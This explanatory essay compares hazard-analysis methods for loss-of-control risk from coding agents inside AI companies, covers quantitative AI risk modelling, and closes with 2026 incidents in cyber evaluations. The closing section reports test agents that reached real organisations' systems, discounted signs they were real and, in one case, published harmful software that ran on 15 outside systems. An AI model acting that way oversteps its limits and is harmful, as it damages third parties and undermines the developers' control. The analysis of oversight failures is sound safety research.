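A coding agent inside an AI company can affect much more than the object detector in an underwater vehicle, which only passes its results to a path planner. The agent may change the company's codebase, which can include the programs people use to train, test and monitor AI models. An analyst therefore has to examine the people and rules around the agent as well as the model.

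In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did this for an imaginary company based on public documents, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company had safeguards such as automated monitoring and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong.

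### The case against the older techniques

Carlucci and colleagues considered most established techniques and set them aside. They object that fault trees and event trees trace accidents to failed parts, miss hazards that arise from interactions, and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

This is too harsh on fault trees, because a basic event doesn't have to be a part failure. In the Apollo 1 fire, two of the three necessary conditions were oxygen and fuel, both present by design, and Williams and Clark put unsafe commands into their tree for the cooling rig. A tree for the coding agent could have the top event T, "a harmful change goes into use". Suppose this requires that the agent writes such a change (H), that the monitoring alert comes too late (M), and that the reviewer either has too many changes to check carefully (V) or relies on the agent's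 own explanation (X). Then

T = HM(V + X) = HMV + HMX.

Both minimal cut sets describe people and procedures working much as usual around one bad change. The fault tree also doesn't need a triggering event, because it starts from the outcome. An event tree does need one. A company's switch to a new model could be that event, but a slow decline in review quality has no obvious starting point. The fault tree's main weakness is that the analyst must already have thought of the overworked reviewer as a possible cause.

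HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear intention. It struggles inside a neural network, but it suits code review, which has a clear purpose because a person checks each change before it joins the codebase. The guide word "no" gives a change that nobody reviews, and "other than" gives a reviewer who checks the agent's explanation instead of the code, which is one of the study's main findings. One objection to HAZOP is that a model might work against its safeguards, but the deviation is the same whether or not the agent intended it. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that FRAM, one of the techniques they chose, assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so this objection can't be a reason to prefer FRAM to HAZOP.

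They reject FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components. That is partly fair, but an FMEA can also list the steps of a process. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image system. Each technique produced 22 entries for the preparation of training data. Both times, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. This could make the system less useful to artists from those groups. Only the STPA list included the possibility that one team sends its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. The comparison supports the point about interactions, but it also shows that FMEA can find hazards nobody had discussed before. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas could have passed from one to the other.

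The case against numerical models is the strongest. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, there is no agreed way to break one down into steps, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are immature. Rasmussen's team could at least use failure records for pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for the steps by which a company might lose control of an agent.

Carlucci and colleagues did not try the rejected techniques on their imaginary company, so they can't show that those techniques would have found less. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, is more cautious and concedes that other systematic techniques might produce similar findings. Mylius mainly compares STPA with the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks, and it is easier to argue that STPA improves on those.

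### STECA: reading a plan for what is missing

STPA works best on a fairly detailed design. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a related technique for the stage when there is only a concept of operations, a written plan of who will do what. It comes from Fleming (2015), *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supervised by Leveson.

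The analyst reads the plan passage by passage and asks what role each person or device plays: controller, actuator, sensor or controlled process. The answers go into a control structure, which the analyst then checks for three kinds of problem:

- a safety responsibility that nobody holds, or that conflicts with another goal;
- a control loop in which the controller lacks a proper goal, a means of acting or feedback;
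- two controllers who could give inconsistent commands to the same process.

In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) applied STECA to an American plan for aircraft to follow computer-generated routes that specify position and time. The plan told air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart and on their agreed routes. These goals conflict if an agreed route leads towards another aircraft. Fleming and Leveson therefore required that separation take priority, and that the separation alert be more prominent when both alerts appear together.

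An earlier analysis of the same plan listed "human error" as the cause of a similar hazard, which is little help to a designer. STECA's developers chose this comparison themselves, but their analysis is clearly more useful.

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and legislation. From this they drew a structure with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and marked each element as stated, implied or absent. They counted about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents gave plenty of detail about monitoring and enforcement but much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the people involved.

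Four control actions had no named executor:

| Control action | Required by California's SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use | Not stated |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter | Yes |
| Pausing, restricting or rerouting use of a model if confidence in it falls | Not stated |
| Reporting safety incidents to the regulator | Yes |

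A related gap is that the documents don't identify who writes the rules or keeps them up to date. They do describe four mechanisms that enforce the rules, such as access controls and sandboxes (the restricted environments in which agents run). Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a company could grant many reasonable exceptions without anyone checking their combined effect.

The most striking gap in authority over deployment is that nobody is named as responsible for pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls, which is the authority a company would need most in an emergency. Carlucci and colleagues describe a wider gap. A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to narrow a deployment. Their own table weakens this claim, because it also gives the safety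 officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have safeguards its public documents don't mention, and they treat each gap in the documents as something for companies to disclose or explain. Combining several companies' documents to describe one imaginary company can also hide gaps. If only one company describes a safeguard, the imaginary company has it, but the other real companies may not.

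### One hazard from loss to constraint

For the STPA, the researchers drew a much simpler structure with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. All three ultimately affect the codebase. The analysis identified eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the model's abilities or degree of autonomy. The table follows that hazard through the analysis.

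| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses control of its code or infrastructure, or loses intellectual property |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenarios | The team sees the problem but its approval procedure is slow; or the warning reaches the team late |
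| Constraint to prevent the hazard | Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities and autonomy |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Constraint if a loss occurs | The company must stop the model, audit its actions, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting |

The analysts needed no failure rates. In response to the first loss scenario, a company could let its safety team stop an agent first and seek approval afterwards. It could also hold drills to measure how long a stop takes.

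However, the hazard is only loosely linked to the unsafe control action. A late stop is mostly a problem of speed, and the study has a separate hazard for an agent that acts faster than people can detect and intervene, but its table doesn't connect the late stop to that hazard. The commands "update the safeguards" and "approve the new model" would be more directly relevant to a mismatch, but the analysts did not examine them because neither is among the seven control actions in the diagram.

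The STECA results could have helped here, because they already included the question of who maintains the rules. Carlucci and colleagues ran all three analyses in parallel for practical reasons, but they recommend using STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, so that each analysis can build on the previous one.

The first constraint also does little more than restate the hazard as a requirement. To follow it, a company must know what its model can do, which is hard with a new model. The second constraint is more useful because it allows for the possibility that the company may get this wrong, but somebody still has to devise a test that would reveal the mistake.

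### FRAM: when ordinary work adds up to danger

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, deals with accidents in which everyone has done roughly what they usually do. The analyst lists the activities, called functions, that make up the work. Each function has an output and up to five other aspects: its input, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies one of these five aspects of the other. For example, monitoring produces a risk score that helps regulate code review.

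The analyst then describes how each output normally varies, for instance by being late or imprecise, and asks what would happen if several outputs were barely acceptable at the same time. "Resonance" is a dangerous combination of such variations.

Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four make up the daily work: a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, the company reviews and integrates the code, and a monitoring team examines what the agent did. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The analysis produced four patterns.

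In the first, controls gradually weaken together because staff are under the same pressure to be productive. They grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. In the second, the company switches to a new model overnight, but its safeguards still suit the old one.

The third pattern is a slow feedback loop. The agent reads the existing codebase before writing more, so as its own work accumulates there, its mistakes can become part of the tests and examples that people use to judge new code. In the fourth pattern, a reviewer checks whether the agent's code matches its explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make this mistake.

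An example with invented numbers shows why drift matters. Suppose three independent safeguards each catch 90% of harmful changes. Then 0.1³, or one in 1,000, gets past all three. If each safeguard's catch rate falls to 80%, 0.2³, or eight in 1,000, get through. If the agents also write three times as much code, with the same share of harmful changes, 24 times as many harmful changes get through as before. Each safeguard still catches most harmful changes, so a manager who looks at them separately might see no problem. The increase could be larger, because the third and fourth patterns would make the safeguards more likely to miss the same things.

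NASA's growing acceptance of damage to the Shuttle's O-rings is a real example of similar drift. It makes the first pattern plausible, but it isn't evidence that the same thing is happening in AI companies. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, usually by observing them, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work is supposed to happen. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software quality issue. Discarding them is a sign of care, but the remaining four are still hypotheses.

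A company could test them with its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. They want auditors to see the full figures in confidence and the public to see summaries, because some details could help an attacker.

They also had to change FRAM's usual assumption that technology is steady and people are variable. A coding agent's output varies about as much as a person's, and the agent works much faster.

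### STPA on the development process

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had already used STPA to study how people build AI systems as well as how they use them. They analysed three cases: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They divided each case into three parts, such as collecting the data, developing the model and using it, and drew a control structure for each part.

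They argue that most reviews of AI look at a dataset or a model on its own and so miss problems between teams. In their cases, feedback was often missing. Model developers often used data that another group had collected earlier, and had no way to tell that group about problems. In the storyboard case, an analyst set safety requirements for the training data, but the data scientists sent no feedback to show whether the data met them. Someone who examined only the finished model might notice poor output without learning that nobody had been responsible for checking the data.

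In the sepsis case, the warning's role depends on the hospital's rules. It is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning is in effect a command, and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model is identical in both cases.

The standard steps of STPA needed few changes, mainly a broader idea of loss that included privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury. The researchers turned their experience into PHASE, a guide for people with no training in system safety, and tried out a draft on four graduate students.

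These cases show that analysts can use STPA on AI development, and they give believable examples of what it can uncover. They are weaker evidence that it finds more than other methods, because nobody compared it with a separate component-level review of the same three systems. Rismani and colleagues also point out that STPA represents every relationship as command and feedback, which doesn't describe well how people make decisions together.

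### Would another team find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Even their own team, using much the same documents, drew 15 controllers for STECA and three for STPA. They chose different levels of detail on purpose, but the STPA diagram could not show the missing policy owners that STECA had revealed.

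*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which deals with software that adjusts itself while running, also identifies the control structure as a major source of variation. Its authors found that following fixed steps to draw the diagram helped them organise their thinking and led them to go back and check details. They expect such steps to make results more consistent, but didn't test this by having several analysts analyse the same system.

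Such a test would need a way to compare lists. Tetteh and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared analyses by different language models. An early version of their tool reported complete disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version looked for shared words but still missed many matches. A method that compared meanings found agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most types of entry. Two human teams could also appear to disagree only because they had worded the same hazard differently.

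In the coding-agent study, a language model wrote about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate copy of the model grouped them into the 35 types in the final table. The researchers checked the results but warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

The study deliberately does not rank its findings, because without data on how often things go wrong, a ranking would look more precise than it was. That is a good reason not to invent probabilities, but a company still has to decide what to do first. It could start with easy fixes, such as naming the person who can pause a model. It could also count how many of the study's six losses each hazard might cause, which is a crude guide but requires no guess about likelihood. Of the eight hazards, only the mismatch between safeguards and abilities is linked to all six losses.

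A pilot at Google suggests that a company could try STPA on one important hazard without a large team. In the pilot, which Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, not AI, and one of STPA's developers co-wrote Google's account of it.

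Analysts cannot use any of the three techniques to discover what a new model can do. An unexpected ability enters the analysis only if somebody thinks to include it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts intended to help analysts identify ways AI might cause a control loop to fail. The prompts cover a simple arrangement with one controller and do not address whether a model's goals match its developers' intentions. The paper leaves groups of interacting agents and systems that modify their own training for later work.

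As with a train door whose controller learned its behaviour from data, analysts can partly avoid the problem by starting with what the agent is permitted to do. They can list the systems it can reach and ask what would happen if it misused each one. This requires someone to keep the list of permissions up to date, and the public documents do not name anyone who does.

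## Putting numbers on AI risk without past accidents

Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards of their imaginary AI company because they had no data on how often things go wrong. But regulators may have to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and they can't determine how dangerous is too dangerous from a list of hazards alone. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate the probability of harms that AI has never caused, or has caused too rarely to provide useful statistics.

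### Why regulators want numbers

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The Code asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate large-scale risks, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and the field still had no agreed definition in September 2026.

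According to the workshop report, California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition gives numbers for the harm but only the word "plausibly" for the likelihood.

The limits AI companies set for themselves are similarly vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies often rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" and generally give no probabilities. A few have used numbers other than probabilities. The AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a limit at a doubling of an operator's productivity but later dropped it.

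*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a good argument for quantifying AI risk. If someone predicts that AI will increase ransomware by 40%, other people can check the prediction and find out which assumption was wrong, but almost any outcome will seem to fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase it.

### PRA for AI: bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the PRA that engineers use for nuclear reactors and replaces the list of parts with a list of "aspects" in four categories. The questions in this table are invented examples for a coding agent.

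| Category | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Can it carry out a plan with many steps? |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Does it know how to get around access controls? |
| Affordances | Tools, connections and surroundings | Which servers can it reach? |
| Impact domains | People, society and the natural world | Who would suffer if a hospital's software stopped? |

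Four more levels narrow each category to individual hazards. The list includes some hazards, but assessors have to add others that fit their system.

Assessors then take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for the system, and hold everything else fixed. For example, they might ask what the coding agent could do if it were much better at planning but had no new permissions. Unlike the techniques in the coding-agent study, this prompts assessors to consider unexpected abilities, but someone still has to judge what is plausible.

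Assessors consider harm from an AI system's skill as well as from its mistakes. An agent could damage a hospital by deleting the wrong file, or by skilfully carrying out a harmful instruction. Ordinary accuracy tests are better at revealing the risk of mistakes.

The assessor next traces routes to harm in both directions. Working forward, the assessor might start with the agent's knowledge of psychology and follow a chain in which the agent writes a convincing email, a hospital employee gives away a password, and an attacker shuts down the appointment system. Working backward from the shutdown, the assessor might notice a different route, in which the agent has legitimate access to the system and installs a faulty update. The forward search resembles FMEA and the backward search resembles a fault tree, but they start from aspects and harms instead of broken parts.

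Finally, the assessor places each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band. The numbers come from the assessor's judgement, guided by test results, tables of reference examples and any experience with similar systems. The assessor must record the assumptions and reasons behind each choice. A software workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Giving a probability as a band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but the band can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose a scenario has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.1 and 10 a year. A regulator with a limit of one expected death a year could not tell whether the system exceeded it.

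Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision to cover many kinds of harm. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first search, when the biggest danger is leaving something out.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made the opposite choice and studied nine types of attack in detail. These ranged from phishing by amateurs, who trick people with fake messages, to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, the researchers estimated

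yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the model splits it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The steps might include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and encrypting the files. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack works only if every step succeeds. Experts estimate the chance of each step succeeding, assuming the previous one worked, and the model multiplies these chances together.

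The researchers first model attackers who get no useful help from AI, then estimate how much an AI of a given ability would change each figure in the model. They measure ability by the hardest task the AI can solve on one of two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Risk without AI | Crime data, threat reports and case studies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely; one expert reviewed each model |
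| Ability of the AI | The hardest task solved on Cybench or BountyBench |
| Effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms | Nine cybersecurity experts |
| Effect of AI on the other eight types of attack | A language model playing five experts; a human expert looked for implausible answers |

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The ransomware model had ten uncertain figures and five levels of AI ability, so a complete set was 50 estimates per expert in each round. For the other attacks, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked it for the estimates.

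They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probabilities for individual steps differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Multiplying the three quantities in the formula helps to explain this gap. If each is 54% lower, the total is about a tenth as large, because 0.46³ ≈ 0.1.

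Other results are reasons to distrust the simulated experts. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, the model calculated that the AI of October 2025 would make attackers less dangerous. Murray and colleagues give two reasons: the simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, and their estimates often left out the small chance of an enormous loss.

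That second mistake can greatly distort an estimate. In an invented example, 95% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $100 million, so the average is about $6 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around the typical case will put the average near $1 million, and the risk will seem to fall by five-sixths even if AI has changed nothing.

The link between the tests and the attacks is also weak in places. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from the AI of the time, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well a model can deceive people. The simulated experts justified the increase by citing AI's known skill at writing personal emails. This argument is reasonable but hardly depends on the test scores that are supposed to determine the risk model's estimates.

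Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which ones they disagree with.

### How five rough guesses combine

Consider an attack with five steps, each with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. That is not a very wide range for a step that nobody has measured. The probability that all five succeed lies between

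0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

and

0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 1 in 32.

The probability of each step is uncertain by a factor of 5, so the product of all five is uncertain by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125. Using the middle value of 0.3 for every step gives about 1 in 410, which looks much more precise than it is.

The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because a guess that is too high for one step will often offset one that is too low for another. Analysts can allow for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. If every value between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely, 90% of the results fall between roughly 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 140, a factor of about 25.

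But the errors may not be independent. If AI turns out to be better at hacking than the experts believed, it will probably also be better than they believed at most of the steps. In the extreme case, where all five steps share the same unknown probability, 90% of the results fall between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 39. The range has grown from a factor of 25 to about 1,000, although the range for each step has not changed.

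Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by taking all the figures in each simulated run from the same expert, which keeps the differences between optimistic and pessimistic experts in the result. The method cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

### A Bayesian network for setting limits

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence others. Each node has several possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Given new evidence about one node, the software recalculates the probabilities for the other nodes.

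Murray and colleagues also store their attack models as Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues call for a wider network that covers AI abilities, attackers and defences, and ends in a node with states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable". They illustrate this with phishing.

A small network with invented numbers shows how AI risk could be estimated without past accidents. In this network, whether phishing succeeds at an intolerable rate depends on whether an AI model writes convincing messages and whether email filters are strong.

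| Messages | Filters | Chance of an intolerable success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Weak | 80% |
| Convincing | Strong | 30% |
| Unconvincing | Weak | 20% |
| Unconvincing | Strong | 5% |

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that the model can write convincing messages and a 60% chance that the filters are strong. Averaging over the four rows gives a 23% chance of an intolerable success rate. The model then passes a test of persuasive writing that 90% of capable models pass, but so do 20% of incapable ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises to

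(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the chance of an intolerable success rate rises to 37%. If the regulator's limit is 30%, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

Now suppose the experts had started with a 10% chance that the model was capable. After the same test result, the final figure would be 24%, and the developer could release the model. The network's calculation is correct in both cases, but the decision depends on the experts' first guess. A careful regulator would want to know that before enforcing the limit.

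Jackson and colleagues propose taking the numbers in the tables from model tests, attack records, threat reports and expert opinion. They suggest counting an expert's opinion as a number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 30% might count as 3 successes in 10 imaginary attempts. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. If the expert is more confident and the estimate counts as 100 attempts, the combined estimate is only 35%. The method works well if confident experts are usually right.

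Even good data can be hard to fit into such a table. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but these counts don't measure how much of the increase was due to AI. A 2024 experiment cited by Jackson and colleagues is more informative on this point. Automated, AI-written phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional ones.

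Large networks need a lot of numbers. A node with ten influences that can each be present or absent needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show defenders responding to attackers and attackers then changing their methods.

To check a finished network, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving it only the data from before a known incident and seeing whether it predicts the incident. One incident that could be used is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The check resembles EPRI's hidden-accident test, but anyone who builds the network now already knows about the campaign.

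### When to believe an expert's estimate

All three proposals rely on expert judgement where data are lacking. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence on whether expert judgements of risk deserve special weight. They concluded that such judgements plausibly do, but only where the expert understands the specific mechanism that leads to the outcome. For example, an engineer has a real advantage over other people in calculating how much weight a bridge can bear, but may have none in guessing how often bridges of a new kind will collapse.

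Relevant past cases and prompt feedback also help people become good at forecasting, but experts on major accidents rarely have either. Rae and Alexander describe an experiment in which insurance underwriters estimated death rates, a subject they dealt with at work, and did only slightly better than ordinary people. In studies where nobody knew the answers in advance, experts gave narrower ranges than others without being more accurate. This is a problem for a Bayesian network that gives confident experts more weight.

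Some AI risks meet these conditions better than others. A security specialist understands how an attacker uses a stolen password, has seen many cases and often learns whether a defence worked, so their estimate for one step of a common attack deserves some trust, though less once AI starts to change how that step works. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI model escaping its developers' control. The mechanism is poorly understood and there are no past catastrophes to learn from, so a forecaster could give the same wrong probability for years without finding out.

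The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a problem into parts makes forecasts more accurate. Small errors may cancel, and specialists can each answer the part they know. But whoever chose the parts may have chosen badly, and experts who fill in someone else's diagram don't get to use what they know about how the parts fit together.

Averaging several experts has better support. If the true probability is 10% and two experts guess 4% and 20%, their average of 12% is closer than either guess. If they guess 4% and 6%, the average of 5% is no better than picking one guess at random, because both err in the same direction. Five experts simulated by one language model may well share their errors. The human experts in the ransomware study gave more varied answers.

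Some researchers test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Critics reply that such tests reward skill at expressing uncertainty, which may matter less on a new problem than knowledge of the subject. Rae and Alexander report that this dispute was still going on after 25 years.

### The record of quantitative risk assessment

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), Rae, Alexander and McDermid looked for evidence that numerical risk assessments are accurate. The most useful evidence came from exercises in which several teams used the same data to estimate civilian deaths from a gas release at the same industrial plants. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million.

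If two teams' risk estimates differ by a factor of a million, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Rae and colleagues therefore reject the claim that numerical risk assessments generally give an accurate figure for total risk. They consider it plausible but untested that calculating risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers. They believe a good assessment probably helps people design safer systems, because it makes them examine how accidents happen.

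The teams were free to choose their methods. A shared standard might have brought their answers closer together, but it would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

Rae and colleagues also list flaws that reviewers can look for, arranged in levels. At the lowest level, the record is so incomplete that nobody can repeat the assessment. At the next, the analysts have made serious mistakes, such as leaving out software or human error. Treating dependent events as independent belongs to a higher level, because an assessment with that flaw may still be roughly right. One warning sign on the list is a result that exactly meets an outside target. Regulators should watch for this if developers calculate their own risk and need a number below the limit.

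### Where the modellers disagree

The three proposals' lead authors also co-wrote the workshop report, so its criticisms come partly from people who have themselves proposed ways to quantify AI risk.

Participants disagreed most clearly about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can show how one step affects another, but every extra figure needs evidence. Five figures form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten figures form 45. Most current models assume that the figures are independent, an assumption the report says is rarely justified. Some participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because it could give a false sense of accuracy.

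Participants also disagreed about using language models as simulated experts. Specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive, so several participants wanted to test language models as a substitute or supplement. Others objected that nobody had shown the models' answers to be accurate. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI is is also circular, and a more capable model might have reason to give a misleading answer.

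There was more agreement that many current models provide only a lower limit on risk, because they add up the risk from a few chosen scenarios and leave out the rest. A regulator who wants assurance that the total risk is below some level needs an upper limit. The margins that Benjamin and colleagues calculated for rockets cannot be used to account for the omitted scenarios, because those margins depend on long flight records.

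Participants also expected the baseline to get harder to measure. As more attackers use AI, researchers will have fewer recent examples of attacks without it. They may then have to run experiments in which some novices get help from AI and others do not. Such an experiment could test one step of a model, but it could not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether to publish a number

Analysts who put a number on a risk have to reveal assumptions that words can hide. Two experts who both call a step "possible" may never notice that they disagree about how likely it is. If one gives it a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, they can look for the reason, and they can revise their estimates when a new test or attack changes the evidence.

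Numbers can also help compare safeguards when the total risk is very uncertain. In the five-step attack, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the total probability, whether that was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 32, so it is clearly more useful than one that cuts the chance of another step by a tenth. The workshop report similarly suggests that whether different models rank safeguards in the same order may matter more than whether they produce the same total.

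The case for withholding the number is that people tend to remember it and forget the uncertainty, as readers of the Reactor Safety Study's summary did. Overlooking a scenario can also distort the comparison between safeguards. Suppose the analysts put the five-step attack at 1 in 410 but missed a simpler attack with a probability of 1 in 100. The total probability would then be about five times their estimate, and the safeguard that seemed to halve the risk would reduce it by only about 10%.

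These objections rule out using a single figure to certify that a new AI system is safe. They are weaker against publishing a range with the source of every input and a list of what the analysts left out. Experts can then challenge the inputs, and a developer can use the estimates to choose between safeguards while continuing to look for other ways the system could cause harm.

Regulators can use fixed requirements as well as probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. They would like similar guarantees for AI but note that developers cannot yet prove much about how a model will behave. A fixed requirement can apply to the model's surroundings instead. For example, a regulator could forbid connecting an untested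 agent to a hospital's network, and an inspector could check for the connection without estimating how likely the agent is to misuse it.

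## AI agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that agents under test had entered the computers of real organisations over an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. A rule that keeps untested agents away from real systems works only if somebody checks for such connections. Analysts now have some real failures to study, and can ask where the older techniques would have placed the problem and how far a few failures make up for the missing data.

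### What happened in the tests

All four companies had used Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before releasing a model, developers run such tests to learn how dangerous its hacking skills are, and they usually switch off the filters that would block attacks in ordinary use.

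Anthropic began searching its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, among records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a fuller account of the four incidents, which involved seven runs.

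| Model | What the agent wrote about its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The outside machines belonged to the exercise | Tried eight times to give up, but the command to end the task did not work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real company | Carried on, usually assuming that the company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was a simulation | Published harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems |
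| Internal research model | At first a simulation, later real | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In every case, Anthropic had told the agent in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The agents discounted signs that the systems they reached were real. Mythos 5, for example, took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

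Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the agents kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the recorded runs with the evidence altered. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

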